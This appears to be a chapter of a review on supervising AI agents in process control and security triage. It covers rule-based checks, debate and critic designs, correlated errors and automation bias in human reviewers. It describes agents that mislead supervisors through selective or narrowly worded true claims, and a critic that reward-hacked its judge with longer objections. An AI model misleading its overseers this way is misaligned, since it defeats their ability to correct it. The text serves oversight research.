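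The system therefore needs a fallback when a proposal is rejected. In the reactor, a preset control policy took over after too many failed attempts, and Vyas and colleagues counted those runs as failures even if the plant kept operating. The monitoring software also told the agents what the fault was, which a real supervisor may not know. A digital twin can test an action only against faults that somebody has already modelled.

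### Checking proposals against drawings

An agent's proposal can be checked against plant drawings without predicting how the plant will behave. In *Safe integration of Large Language Models into industrial process control* (Schall, 2026), the language model observes and advises, but fixed software makes the decisions. The software traces connections through the piping diagram. It checks that the equipment exists, that it can be operated remotely, and that the proposal fits the position the equipment takes when it fails. It also checks what the change would affect downstream. A separate list names forbidden actions for each scenario.

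Schall tried this on five synthetic scenarios, three of them based on the Tennessee Eastman process, a simulated chemical plant that control researchers have used since 1993. Across 50 runs, the language models proposed unsafe actions 10% to 70% of the time, depending on the scenario. The checks caught every error of the kinds they covered, both in these runs and in 43 other proposals that Schall wrote to test them.

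This is strong evidence that fixed checks work as intended, since language models often made these mistakes and the software stopped them. But a perfect score on the errors the checks cover does not measure how many other errors there are. For example, opening a real, working, permitted valve at the wrong moment could pass every check on the drawing.

Someone also has to put the drawings into a form that software can search. *A Tutorial on Autonomous Fault-Tolerant Control Using Knowledge-Grounded LLM Agents* (2026) calls collecting and encoding the diagrams, interlock lists and operating limits the largest cost of deploying such agents, and people still have to review automatic extraction where safety depends on it. The tutorial treats this as a one-time cost for each plant, which is too optimistic if the plant changes. After an unrecorded modification, the software will keep testing proposals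 against pipes that have been removed.

### How deeply security agents investigate

A security agent can reach the right verdict without investigating. If most alerts about stolen credentials are real, an agent that calls them all real will usually be right, and its report may only reword the alert. Begimher and colleagues call this *alert parroting*. To measure it, they replayed attacks in controlled cloud accounts, based on 129 real incident patterns. This produced 794 test cases, including 475 attacks. Security engineers listed the facts that a thorough investigation should establish and marked those that were not in the alert, such as which files an attacker had opened.

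The agent recognised 97.1% of the attacks and correctly dismissed 73.4% of the harmless cases, but it reported only 41.9% of the facts that required investigation. That last figure is probably too high, because it equals the highest result among the four types of attack, which range from 18.0% to 41.9%. The overall average should be about 34% if every case counts equally. In the malicious-file cases, the agent recognised 96.3% of the attacks but found only 18.0% of the facts, largely because CloudTrail does not record what happens inside a machine.

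The missing facts matter because they determine the response. If an agent correctly reports a stolen password but not the second account that the attacker created with it, staff may disable only the account whose password was stolen. A supervisor who sees only the verdict can't notice the omission. If the agent instead listed its claims about which accounts the attacker used, along with what it checked for each, the supervisor could at least see what it had not examined.

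Running queries can also improve the verdict. Eilertsen and colleagues gave four small models a vague alert and a statistical overview of half an hour of web-server logs, recorded during an attack. In 400 runs, the models never called the activity malicious, and in 136 they called it harmless. When they could choose queries and read the results, they gave the correct verdict in 370 runs and wrongly called the activity harmless in only 7. On half an hour of harmless logs, they wrongly called the activity malicious in 2 of 400 runs, though GPT-5-mini answered "uncertain" all 100 times. The 400 attack runs all used the same attack, which included 286 failed logins to one account, so the experiment doesn't show how often queries would expose a subtler intruder.

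### Agreement between a model's own predictions

Some systems test whether a model agrees with itself before it acts. Hammar, Alpcan and Lupu (2026), in *Hallucination-Resistant Security Planning with a Large Language Model*, have a model suggest three possible next steps in recovering from an attack. For each one, the model predicts how many further steps the recovery will take. The system then calculates a score from the variance of the three predictions, a measure of how far apart they are:

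consistency = e^(−0.9 × variance)

If the predictions are 5, 5 and 5, the variance is zero and the consistency is 1. If they are 5, 5 and 6, the consistency is 0.82. The threshold is 0.9, so when the predictions are whole numbers, a disagreement of even one step stops the system from acting. It then asks for outside feedback, such as from a digital twin or a security expert, and tries again.

On 25 recorded incidents, the system needed an average of 12.02 actions to recover, compared with 16.21 for the best of three larger models working without it. Abstaining when the score was low reduced the share of useless or harmful actions from 6% to 2%. But it also led to an average of 2.24 requests for feedback, about half of them unnecessary.

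Hammar and colleagues also prove that, with a suitable threshold, no more than a chosen share of useless actions, here 5%, will get past the check. They set the threshold using 100 cases in which the model's choice was useless, and the guarantee holds only if new cases come from the same distribution. An attacker with a new method may produce cases from a different one.

A more basic limitation is that the three predictions all come from the same model, and the score never compares them with the logs. If the model mistakenly identifies the mail server as infected, it may predict three times that cleaning the server will take four more steps, and get a perfect score for consistency. By the definition used here, that result is not a checkable claim, because it still relies on trusting the agent. The outside feedback can provide a real test, but the system requests it only when the model's predictions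 differ.

### True claims that mislead

Suppose 50 claims about PAY-07 are relevant, and three are false. The agent reports 20 of the true ones, with a query for each. The supervisor's software runs the queries and confirms all 20 claims, so the supervisor concludes that the machine is safe. Checking the reported claims would not reveal the problem, because they are all true and only the agent's selection is misleading.

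An agent can report claims selectively without intending to. Selective reporting is an easy way to look good, so choosing agents by how good they look can favour it. An agent can also be selective in how it words a claim. If its action would make a tank overflow after 40 minutes, it could still truthfully report that "the level stays within limits for the next 30 minutes".

It is best for the supervisor, rather than the agent, to decide in advance which claims the agent must make, so that a missing claim counts as a failure. Medical researchers similarly register what they will measure before a trial so that they can't later report only the flattering results. Misra and colleagues apply this to industrial advice. A profile of the plant, written beforehand, specifies the evidence, authority and procedures that each proposal needs, and how far ahead the simulation must run. The system under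 evaluation cannot shorten that period, and a proposal that fails one essential check cannot make up for it by doing well on others. *Engineering process plants as code in the age of agentic AI* (2026) recommends that every proposed change also state its preconditions and expected outcomes, so that reviewers can see which checks ran.

A fixed list covers only the dangers its writers thought of, and an attacker who learns what is on it can avoid those activities. Developers may also tune an agent until it passes the listed tests, even if it gets no better at finding attacks. The supervisor can make this harder by adding some claims at random after the agent has reported. If software draws 10 of 50 possible claims each day, a claim that stays false has a 20% chance of being drawn on any given day and a 67% chance of being drawn at least once in five days. Somebody still has to write the possible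 claims, so random selection cannot cover dangers that nobody thought of.

Requiring claims also brings back the problem of false alarms. The invented agent dismisses 9,882 alerts a day. If each dismissal needs five claims, software must run 49,410 tests a day, which a computer can do easily. But if 1% of them fail for harmless reasons, such as a new employee's first login, people would have about 494 failures to investigate each day. At ten minutes each, that would take about 82 hours, so the company would have to require fewer claims for routine dismissals or decide which failures to leave uninvestigated.

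## Having a second system argue against the first

A fixed list of required claims leaves gaps, so a company can also have a second system, the critic, look for what the agent missed or got wrong. In the PAY-07 example, all four queries found nothing even though an attacker was using a payroll clerk's password. A critic that searched the same logs might object that the clerk's account had sent two gigabytes to a file-sharing site it had never used before. The supervisor could then ask about that one upload instead of a day of records.

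Adversarial critique means that a system tries to find fault with a conclusion before anyone relies on it. In *self-review*, the agent criticises its own work, usually with its earlier reasoning still in its context (the text a language model works from). An *independent critic* works in a separate context without the agent's private reasoning, and may be a different model. In a *debate*, two systems compete to persuade a judge, who may be a person or another model.

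Experiments often compare debate with *consultancy*, where a single system argues for an answer and the judge may question it. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that a person deciding whether to accept one model's answer is in much the same position as the consultancy judge.

### Why criticism might work

In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed training two agents to argue against each other before a human judge. Their central claim is that in this game "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie", and they say only experiments can settle whether this is true.

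Suppose the security agent reports that 40 of the day's 10,000 alerts involved the payroll server, when the true number is 41. The supervisor can't recheck all 10,000, but the critic can ask the agent for separate counts for the two halves of the list. The two counts must add up to 40, so at least one is wrong. The critic identifies a wrong one, and the agent splits that half again. After at most 14 rounds, the agent and the critic disagree about a single alert, which the supervisor can open. Irving and colleagues describe this procedure for counting prime numbers. They prove that debate between perfect players lets a judge with limited computing power settle much harder questions than it could check directly.

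This works only if a flaw is easier to show than to find, and sometimes it isn't. A computer can quickly prove that a large number is not prime without finding any of its factors. Similarly, *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) describes arguments in which one of many steps is wrong but neither side can feasibly work out which. A security agent might dismiss an incident based on 200 small judgements that each look reasonable. A critic could be confident that some of them are wrong but unable to identify which. The paper proposes that the second system estimate how likely each step is to be true, so it doesn't have to name the false one.

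The critic must also have the same data as the agent, because with only the agent's report it could not identify which half of the list had the wrong count.

Finally, the judge must be able to check the disputed point. Irving and colleagues let the debaters show the judge small pieces of a large input, but this works only if the debaters can't fake those pieces. They note that debating how a coin landed is useless if nobody ever reveals the coin. In the counting example, the supervisor must be able to open the last alert and understand it.

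Later theory made debate cheaper. The original proposal assumed that an honest debater could carry out computations too long for any real machine. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023), in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, designed debates that the honest side can win with a feasible amount of computation. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Debate is efficient with your time*, calculated how little the judge needs to read. One side writes out the result of every step in a computation, and the other points to a step that it considers wrong. The judge reads the number of that step, its result and its two inputs:

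bits read = log₂(number of steps) + 3

For a computation of about a million steps, the judge reads only 23 bits, but may also need to read part of the original input. Each step in this model is a simple logical operation with a definite right answer, unlike a claim such as "This login is normal for an accountant."

### Experiments with judges who lack the evidence

Irving and colleagues tested debate on images of handwritten digits. The judge, a small image classifier, saw only six pixels of each image. When the pixels were chosen at random, it recognised 59.4% of the digits. Then an honest program and a lying one took turns choosing the pixels. The liar could choose misleading pixels but could not alter their values. The honest program won 88.9% of the time.

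In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023), people argued about a short story that the judge could not read, quoting passages from it. Judges did better with debate than with a single consultant, who often obscured the relevant evidence. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) reports that debate does not significantly outperform asking a weak judge model directly when no information is hidden from the judge. So some of the benefit probably comes from bringing evidence to the judge. That is encouraging for people supervising agents that read telemetry, because missing evidence is their main difficulty. But they would need something like a verified quotation, such as a log record that independent software fetches.

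Adhikari and Lapata (2025), in *Debating for Better Reasoning*, tested a judge without that protection. Two models that could see an image argued about it before a text-only judge, which had only their descriptions and arguments. On questions where the two disagreed, the weakest of four debaters was right 30.7% of the time on its own. The judge was right 46.5% of the time after questioning that model alone and 59.3% after debates involving it. For the strongest debater, the figures were 55.0%, 59.9% and 60.5%, so debate added almost nothing to questioning that model alone. The judge was a larger model than the debaters, and some of the improvement may have come from its better reasoning.

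A critic that can't see the source may do harm. Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, compared AI judges with and without the material that an answer had to respect. On one benchmark, the best judge without the source scored 0.587, where 0.5 is chance, and the worst judge with it scored 0.775. The judges' prices differed by a factor of 10 to 17, so paying for a better judge did not make up for the missing source. In another test, a model met 84% of its instructions at first, but only 70% after revising its work using criticism from a judge that had not seen the task. It met 87% when told to revise without any criticism.

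Kumar and colleagues also found that a judge kept 98% of its recall when given only the most relevant 11% of the source, so a critic may not need to read everything. But they selected the parts closest to the claims under review, and the evidence of a missed attack may not be close to anything in the agent's report. Seeing the original also matters for images. *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges* (2026) found that judges given a blank image in place of the original became worse at telling right answers from wrong ones in 40 of 44 combinations of judge and condition.

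In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) asked people without expertise to choose between a true and a false statement about an unfamiliar technology, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and choose again. About half had started with a mistaken belief about the topic. Participants' accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%, a real improvement that still left them not far above the 50% they would get by guessing. Consultancy did not help. Among AI judges, GPT-5.2 improved from 85% to 90% and Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85% to 79%, though the fall could be due to chance.

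The consultant in that experiment had to argue for the false statement half the time, so consultancy looks worse than asking a model for its honest opinion would. *Confirmation bias* (2025) reported that there was no known public test in which an oversight method helped human judges more than open consultation with a leading model. The comparison by Carro and colleagues does not provide such a test.

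In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) paired strong models with weaker judges on programming and logic problems to find out when a critic helps. Critics helped in three of five pairings, where they made the judge 7 to 10 percentage points less likely to accept a wrong answer. In those pairings, the critic was better than the judge at recognising wrong answers, and the judge checked the objections instead of repeating them. A single critique gave nearly all the benefit, and further rebuttals made no measurable difference. Five pairings are too few to establish a general rule, but the need to check objections is a problem for a supervisor who can't read the logs.

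A critic can also learn to win without being right. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a model to play both solver and critic on mathematics problems before a weaker AI judge. With the critic, the judge remained reliable for longer, and the solver's best accuracy was 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without it. But in early runs the judge favoured longer objections, so the critic wrote longer and longer ones and won almost every time. Limiting objections to 150 words prevented this but left less room for good objections.

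### Five ways to investigate an alert

Tsegai and colleagues provide the most detailed evidence on security alerts. They built ALERT-BENCH, which replays recorded logs from a four-day attack scenario through a working SIEM. An AI system starts with one alert, chooses what to search for, and then escalates or dismisses the alert. The main test used 1,247 alerts, 225 of them from attacks.

They first compared five common methods, all using GPT-4.1 and the same search tools. Direct-Prompt makes a few searches and decides in one pass. ReAct uses each result to choose the next search. Self-Consistency runs ReAct three times and takes the majority verdict. Self-Refine reviews and revises its own verdict, and Chain-of-Verification writes and answers checking questions before revising. Direct-Prompt, the simplest, did best but still missed 40.4% of the attacks. Chain-of-Verification used more than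 six times as many tokens and missed 70.2%.

Many misses followed empty searches. ReAct dismissed 98.6% of the attack alerts when it retrieved no records, compared with 30.3% when at least one search returned something. The models often treated an empty search as a reason to close the alert, without checking whether they had searched enough of the relevant data. Claims about coverage are meant to prevent this mistake.

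The mistake is easy to overlook because most alerts are harmless. Across the five methods, investigations that retrieved nothing led to 937 correct dismissals and 211 missed attacks. Attacks made up 18.4% of the alerts dismissed after empty searches, almost the same as their 18.0% share of all alerts. This comparison, which is not in the study, suggests that the supervisor could learn nothing from such a dismissal about whether an alert was harmless.

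An empty search may not have caused every one of those misses, since an attack that leaves only one trace is hard to search for and to recognise. Empty searches also don't explain the other 391 misses, which happened even though the system had found some records. In four of the five methods, the system found fewer records on average before dismissing an alert than before escalating one, although a dismissed alert may get no further review.

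Self-review made the results worse. Self-Refine changed 95 verdicts, repairing 16 errors and introducing 79. In 74 of those cases, it only reinterpreted the records it already had, without retrieving new ones. Most of its changes turned dismissals into escalations, and its false alarms rose from 8 to 65. Chain-of-Verification repaired 25 errors and introduced 132, mostly by dismissing alerts it had correctly escalated. So self-review did not consistently make verdicts more cautious or less cautious.

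The methods often missed different attacks, even though they used the same model. A company that escalated every alert flagged by any of the five methods would have sent its analysts 199 of the 225 attack alerts (88%), but also 143 harmless ones.

### How AIDA divides the work

Tsegai and colleagues then built AIDA (Adversarial Investigation and Dialectical Analysis), which has four roles:

- The **Strategist** chooses the searches and commits to a proposed verdict, citing evidence for it.
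- The **Executor** is ordinary software without a language model. It runs the searches and records whether each one returned records, found nothing or failed.
- The **Adversary** sees the proposed verdict and the evidence, but not the Strategist's private reasoning. It looks for evidence against the verdict and for important gaps, but cannot run searches itself.
- The **Judge** makes the final decision or asks for another round of searches, up to a total of three rounds.

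They share an Investigation Ledger, where the system can add entries but cannot overwrite earlier ones. The ledger preserves the searches, the proposed verdict, the objections and the decision. An analyst could read it to see how the system reached a dismissal, though the study did not test how analysts would use it.

AIDA also has a stricter standard for dismissing an alert than the five earlier methods do. The Judge needs concrete evidence of malicious activity to escalate an alert. It can dismiss one only if it has positive evidence of a harmless explanation or if the investigation is complete enough to justify closing the alert. AIDA ran an average of 4.8 searches before a dismissal and 2.3 before an escalation.

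In one case, the Strategist flagged seven successful logins to an email account within three minutes as an attack, with 95% confidence. The Adversary objected that there had been no failed logins and that all seven came from one internal address, as they would if a mail program kept reconnecting. The Judge correctly dismissed the alert as harmless.

On the same 1,247 alerts, AIDA missed 7 attacks (3.1% of them) and sent 230 alerts (18.4% of the total) to analysts, of which 218 were real attacks. It cost about 11 cents an alert, so the invented company would pay about $1,100 a day.

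### What the critic contributed

The Judge overruled the Strategist 31 times and was right every time. All 31 corrections removed false alarms, cutting the total from 43 to 12. None recovered a missed attack, so the Strategist had already flagged all 218 attacks that AIDA caught. Every investigation ended in the first round, so the Adversary's objections never led to another search.

Tsegai and colleagues also tested AIDA with some roles removed, on 300 alerts, 54 of them from attacks. The counts below follow from the precision and recall they report.

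| Roles | Attacks missed | False alarms | Tokens per alert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strategist alone | 4 | 5 | 6,737 |
| Strategist and Adversary, who decides | 3 | 9 | 14,589 |
| Strategist and Judge | 2 | 4 | 15,383 |
| All three | 4 | 1 | 36,988 |

The full system missed as many attacks as the Strategist did alone. Adding the Adversary to the Strategist and Judge removed three false alarms, but the system missed two more attacks and used more than twice as many tokens. If a missed attack is 50 times as bad as a false alarm, the version without the Adversary did best. These differences involve only a few alerts, so they could easily be due to chance. The clearest result is that letting the critic make the final decision raised the number of false alarms from one to nine, so the system should not do that.

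Most of the improvement over the five earlier methods therefore seems to come from the Strategist. Its instructions describe dismissal as the higher-stakes decision and require it to try other searches when the first ones find little. It also must not treat a lack of supporting records as evidence that an alert is harmless. The Executor's records help by distinguishing empty searches from failed ones. The experiment varied only the roles, so it can't show how much each of these other features contributed.

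Dividing the work among agents can reduce false alarms even without a critic. *CORTEX* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2025) used separate agents to classify an alert, gather evidence and reach a verdict. The false-positive rate was 14.2%, compared with 24.9% for a single agent that used tools, but the median time per alert rose from 45 to 152 seconds.

The choice of model also matters. AIDA did as well on the 300 alerts with Qwen3.5 9B, a small open model, as with GPT-4.1. With Llama 3.1 8B, it found only 9% of the attacks, and additional rounds corrected 18 verdicts but made 33 correct ones wrong.

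### How much the benchmark can show

A filter that escalated only the alerts from two rules, both triggered when a web server rejects a request, would have caught 97.8% of the attacks with no false alarms, slightly better than AIDA on both measures. Tsegai and colleagues did not test such a filter, but this result, calculated from their published counts, shows how little the attacks varied.

AIDA caught 217 of the 220 alerts from the two kinds of web scanning in the scenario, but only one of the other five attack alerts. Five are too few to estimate a rate, as Tsegai and colleagues note. AIDA's instructions include the sensible advice that a scanning alert's own contents may be the only signal, which applies to nearly every attack in the sample. The researchers had adjusted the instructions using 170 other alerts from the same scenario. Much of the fall in misses from 40.4% to 3.1% may therefore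 come from handling scanning alerts correctly.

This objection applies less to the findings on empty searches and self-review, because they describe how the methods went wrong on alerts that the methods could have recognised. But these findings also come mostly from web scanning, and an attacker who uses a stolen password might expose different weaknesses.

Results on a second scenario, wardbeck, are somewhat reassuring. Wardbeck included password cracking and data theft as well as scanning, and 20 of its 337 alerts (about 6%) were attacks. AIDA caught 19 of the 20, with two false alarms. With so few attack alerts, its true recall on alerts like these could plausibly be anywhere from about 76% to 99%.

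AIDA's precision would also be much lower in ordinary traffic. In the main test, 95% of the alerts it escalated were real attacks, and it wrongly escalated about 1.2% of the harmless ones. At the same error rates, it would escalate about 117 false alarms and 19 real attacks a day at the invented company, so its precision would be 14%.

### When both systems miss the same thing

If the agent and the critic accept the same false conclusion, the supervisor receives a report without objections, just as when the conclusion is right. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, call this false agreement. Its rate depends on each system's error rate, p₁ and p₂, and on the correlation between their errors, ρ:

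both wrong = p₁p₂ + ρ × √(p₁(1 − p₁)) × √(p₂(1 − p₂))

Suppose the invented agent and its critic each miss 10% of attacks. If their errors are independent, 1% of attacks get past both. If their errors have a correlation of 0.36, 4.2% do. With 20 attacks a day, that correlation raises the number of undetected attacks from one or two a week to about six.

Using models from different developers may help only slightly. Gorbett and colleagues tested 15 open models on true and false statements, using simple classifiers to read the models' judgements from their internal activity. Pairing models from different families reduced the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26 with one type of classifier. False agreement fell from 9.8% to 8.9% with one type but rose from 8.4% to 8.9% with the other. In the invented example, the same drop in correlation would reduce the share of attacks that both systems miss from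 4.2% to 3.3%. Replacing the critic with one that misses only 5% of attacks would help slightly more, reducing that share to 2.9% even at the original correlation.

The problem may get worse as models improve. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found that more capable models make more similar mistakes, and *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors were more correlated among more accurate models and among models from the same developer.

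People can detect some shared errors without knowing the right answer. Gorbett and colleagues asked models about opposite statements, such as "61 is smaller than 72" and "61 is larger than 72". If two models accept both statements, they must share an error. The test is easy to run, but models can pass it and still be wrong, because their answers are also consistent if both accept the false statement and reject the true one.

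Encouraging systems to agree can create the same problem. In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026) had two models look for the source of their disagreement and let them change their answers. Judges reached the right answer 62.1% of the time, compared with 49.2% after a standard debate. But the model that started with the right answer may adopt the wrong one, which leaves the judge no disagreement to examine. Jiang and colleagues call this an agreement trap.

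Even very different models can make the same mistake if they rely on the same evidence. The one attack that AIDA missed in the wardbeck scenario was part of a scan, in which an attacker requests many web addresses to find out which exist. The Strategist searched for the exact address in the alert, which appeared only once, so the search returned only the original alert. The Adversary and the Judge saw the same incomplete evidence, and all three agreed to dismiss the alert. A critic with its own search tools might have looked for other requests from the same source and found the rest of the scan. But if the web server had not logged those requests, a critic relying on its logs could not have found them.

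## How people use an AI's verdict

A company can have a person make the final check after the agent and the critic. That person usually sees the agent's verdict before looking at the evidence, and may then repeat the agent's mistakes.

### Reliance and independent judgement

*Reliance* means letting a system's output determine or influence a decision. It is sensible when the system is right more often than the person would be. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) distinguishes misuse (relying on automation too much) from disuse (relying on it too little, often because of false alarms).

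*Automation bias* is the tendency to accept an automated verdict and discount evidence against it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) notes that it leads people both to act on wrong advice and to overlook problems the system did not flag. Psychologists call the first an error of commission and the second an error of omission. A security supervisor makes an error of commission by disconnecting a healthy machine because the agent called it infected, and an error of omission by closing the alert for a real attack because the agent dismissed it.

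An *independent judgement* is one a person forms from the evidence before learning anyone else's answer. Suppose an agent misses 10% of attacks, and a reviewer working alone would miss 20%. If their mistakes are unrelated, 2% of attacks get past both. If the reviewer sees the agent's verdicts first and accepts half of its misses, 5% get past both. The reviewer's agreement is also weaker evidence that the agent is right, because a reviewer who follows the agent will often agree when it is wrong.

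Wrong ratings from an AI can mislead even very experienced radiologists. In *Augmentation or erosion?*, Dratsch and colleagues gave 27 radiologists mammograms with ratings that supposedly came from an AI. The first ten ratings were correct, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the rating was wrong, accuracy fell from about 80% to 20% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82% to 46% among very experienced ones.

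It may help if people make their own judgement before they see the AI's. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), medical experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in tissue samples, then could revise their estimates after seeing an AI's. In 67 of 560 assessments, they moved to the AI's side of an important threshold. These changes corrected 29 errors but introduced 38, so wrong advice overturned a correct judgement in about 7% of assessments. The two experiments used different tasks, so the difference between their results does not measure how much judging first helps.

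### Microsoft's phishing trial

Bono (2025), in *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent*, tested how security analysts use the verdicts of a Microsoft product. The 167 analysts, all from outside the company, each sorted 25 emails that Microsoft employees had reported as suspicious. Before deciding whether an email was malicious, they could look at screenshots, its text, a list of its links and cleaned attachments, but their instructions told them not to visit the links. Bono assigned them at random to three groups:

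- **Control** (52 analysts): the emails came in random order, with no mention of AI.
- **Informed** (56 analysts): the emails that the agent called malicious came first, and analysts saw each verdict with a short explanation. Bono told them that about 80% of the agent's "malicious" verdicts and 95% of its "not malicious" verdicts were correct.
- **Blind** (59 analysts): the emails came in the same order as for the informed group, but nobody told the analysts that an AI had sorted them.

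The emails came from a set of 93, 11 of them malicious. The agent had classified all 93 correctly, so Bono had to plant errors. For a planted miss, he labelled a malicious email "not malicious" and added an explanation that would fit a harmless one. For a planted false alarm, he did the reverse. Each analyst's queue contained one planted miss, one planted false alarm, four other malicious emails and 19 other harmless ones.

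The table shows how often analysts in the control and informed groups were wrong. The control group saw the same kinds of email, but not the agent's verdicts.

| Email | Agent's verdict | Control group wrong | Informed group wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious | Malicious | 18% | 12% |
| Malicious | Not malicious (planted) | 17% | 46% |
| Harmless | Not malicious | 35% | 14% |
| Harmless | Malicious (planted) | 48% | 54% |

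The control group missed about the same share of malicious emails in both rows, as expected, because the planted misses came from the same 11 emails. Informed analysts missed 12% when the agent was right and 46% when it wrongly called the email safe. Each analyst saw only one planted miss, so roughly 26 of 56 informed analysts missed theirs, compared with 9 of 52 in the control group. A gap this large is unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.001).

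The verdicts also helped. Informed analysts wrongly flagged 14% of ordinary harmless emails, compared with 35% in the control group.

Informed analysts were not clearly more likely than the control group to accept the agent's false alarms (54% against 48%, p = 0.568), and they spent about 50% longer on malicious emails. Bono concludes that they were not simply approving the agent's "malicious" verdicts. That is probably right, but each analyst saw only one planted false alarm, so the trial could easily have missed a real increase of 20 percentage points in how often analysts accepted them.

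An AI's false alarms can mislead people in other settings, such as reading medical scans. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, inexperienced readers rated 63% of a set of scans as unremarkable without AI, but only 23% when the AI wrongly marked an aneurysm. Very experienced readers rated the same share as unremarkable either way.

The informed group differed from the control group in several ways at once. Its analysts saw the verdicts, explanations and accuracy figures, and they reached the planted miss only after the emails the agent had flagged. The blind group could have shown how much the order mattered, but Bono does not report that group's error rates on planted misses and false alarms.

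### Where the 6.5 comes from

The trial's best-known result is that informed analysts found up to 6.5 times as many malicious emails per minute as the control group. This figure assumes that analysts skip every email the agent calls safe, which is how the product normally works. The informed analysts in the trial actually reviewed all 25 emails. They took about 50 minutes, compared with 57 for the control group, a difference that could be due to chance. (The paper's table labels these times as seconds, but nobody could have inspected 25 emails in 50 seconds.)

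Bono attributes 83% of the gain to skipping emails and 17% to the verdicts and explanations. If people report 1,000 emails and 118 are malicious, the control group has to open all 1,000, while analysts following a perfect agent open only 118.

The figure of 6.5 also holds only if the agent makes no mistakes, as was the case with the 93 emails. On larger samples, Microsoft measured the agent's precision and recall at about 80%. With that accuracy the figure falls to 5.0, or to 3.1 if a fifth of the emails are malicious, though both are still large gains.

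At 80% accuracy, analysts who skipped the emails called safe would find 70% of the malicious emails, compared with 79% for the control group. After adjusting for the analysts' experience, Bono estimates a statistically insignificant loss of 4 percentage points and concludes that the productivity gains do not reduce protection. But the result is also compatible with a loss of about 16 points. The trial was too small to determine whether recall would stay within a narrow band, such as 3 points, which was one of its own questions.

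### Does anyone need to review the emails called safe?

Bono argues that people need not review these emails, because they mostly agree with the agent and reviewing takes a lot of time. However, the informed analysts still caught 54% of the planted misses, and they would have caught none if they had skipped the emails. Their tendency to agree is also an argument for hiding the verdict, since the control group, which never saw one, caught 83%.

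This opposite reading favours *blind review*, in which a person judges a case without knowing what the agent decided. Blind review also has drawbacks. Suppose an agent with 80% precision and recall sorts the 1,000 emails. It calls 882 safe, but about 24 of those are malicious. At the trial's rates, analysts who saw the verdicts would catch about 13 of the 24 and wrongly flag about 120 harmless emails. Analysts reviewing blind would catch about 20, but wrongly flag about 300 and need roughly 35 hours.

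So the informed analysts mainly wanted stronger evidence before calling an email malicious, and were not much worse at telling malicious emails from harmless ones. Wanting stronger evidence was partly reasonable, because they knew that only about one in 20 emails the agent called safe was malicious. Some of what looks like automation bias may therefore be a sensible use of information.

The trial's scoring also favoured agreement. Analysts earned four points for identifying a malicious email and one for identifying a harmless one, and their pay depended on speed as well as accuracy. The table applies the trial's error rates to the 20 emails in each queue that the agent called safe. It compares Bono's scoring with a scheme that gives 50 points for identifying a malicious email.

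| How analysts treat the 20 emails | Points if a catch is worth 4 | Points if a catch is worth 50 |
|---|---|---|
| Accept every verdict | 19 | 19 |
| Review with the verdict visible | 18.5 | 43 |
| Review without the verdict | 15.7 | 54 |

These calculations, which are not in the paper, suggest that skipping the emails is best when missing a phishing email does little harm. Informed review becomes better when catching one is worth more than about five correct dismissals, and blind review when it is worth more than about 14, not counting the analysts' time. A company that loses a day's work to a typical phishing email might reasonably follow Bono's advice, but one that could lose its payroll system probably shouldn't.

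An analyst's agreement is also more reassuring when the analyst hasn't seen the agent's verdict. Before any review, an email that the agent calls safe has a 5% chance of being malicious. That chance falls to 2.7% if an analyst who has seen the verdict agrees, and to 1.4% if the analyst reaches the same conclusion without seeing it.

If nobody reviews the emails the agent marks as safe, the company won't know how many of them are malicious. An agent that started missing a new kind of phishing would then look as accurate as before, and it would send analysts less work.

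### Why telemetry is harder

The analysts in this trial could read the emails. People who had no help from the agent caught most of the malicious ones, so the informed analysts had a basis for disagreeing with the agent. A supervisor looking at encrypted packets or a table of vibration readings may have no such basis, and so could learn to accept every verdict.

Bengio and colleagues describe a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with help from an AI whose answers they could check. Participants were less likely to correct the AI's mistakes when a correction took extra work, or when they had a more favourable attitude towards AI.

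Expertise and incentives also affect how much people defer to an AI. The *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found much weaker evidence of automation bias when experts did tasks from their own work. Many of the studies that found a strong bias used online workers who had little reason to be careful. In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), participants from the US Military Academy at West Point had about 60% lower odds than the general public of following wrong AI advice on an easy task. But the security professionals in Bono's study, who were doing a familiar kind of work, still missed far more malicious emails when the agent called those emails safe.

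Microsoft was testing its own product, and Bono works there. The paper deserves credit for planting errors and reporting an unfavourable result. Still, leading with the 6.5 instead of the 46% suits a company that sells the agent. An independent group should repeat the trial.

### A benchmark without wrong dismissals

The Cloud Security Alliance's *Beyond the Hype* (2025) appears to show a more straightforward benefit. The Alliance, a not-for-profit industry association, tested an AI investigator made by Dropzone AI. It reports that it randomly assigned 148 analysts to work with the product or without AI help. Each analyst investigated unauthorised access to files stored in Amazon's cloud and a series of failed logins to a Microsoft account system. Those with AI finished one investigation 45% faster and the other 61% faster.

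The improvement in accuracy is harder to establish. The association reports gains of 22% and 29%, but Virtualization Review's *Cloud Security Alliance AI Report Goes 'Beyond the Hype'* (2025) gives accuracies of 97% against 86% in one scenario and 85% against 81% in the other, gains of only 13% and 5%. The two accounts may use different measures, but neither explains the discrepancy.

The analysts were also less thorough in their second investigation. Their completeness scores fell by 29% without AI and 16% with it, so the product may help tired analysts follow the necessary steps.

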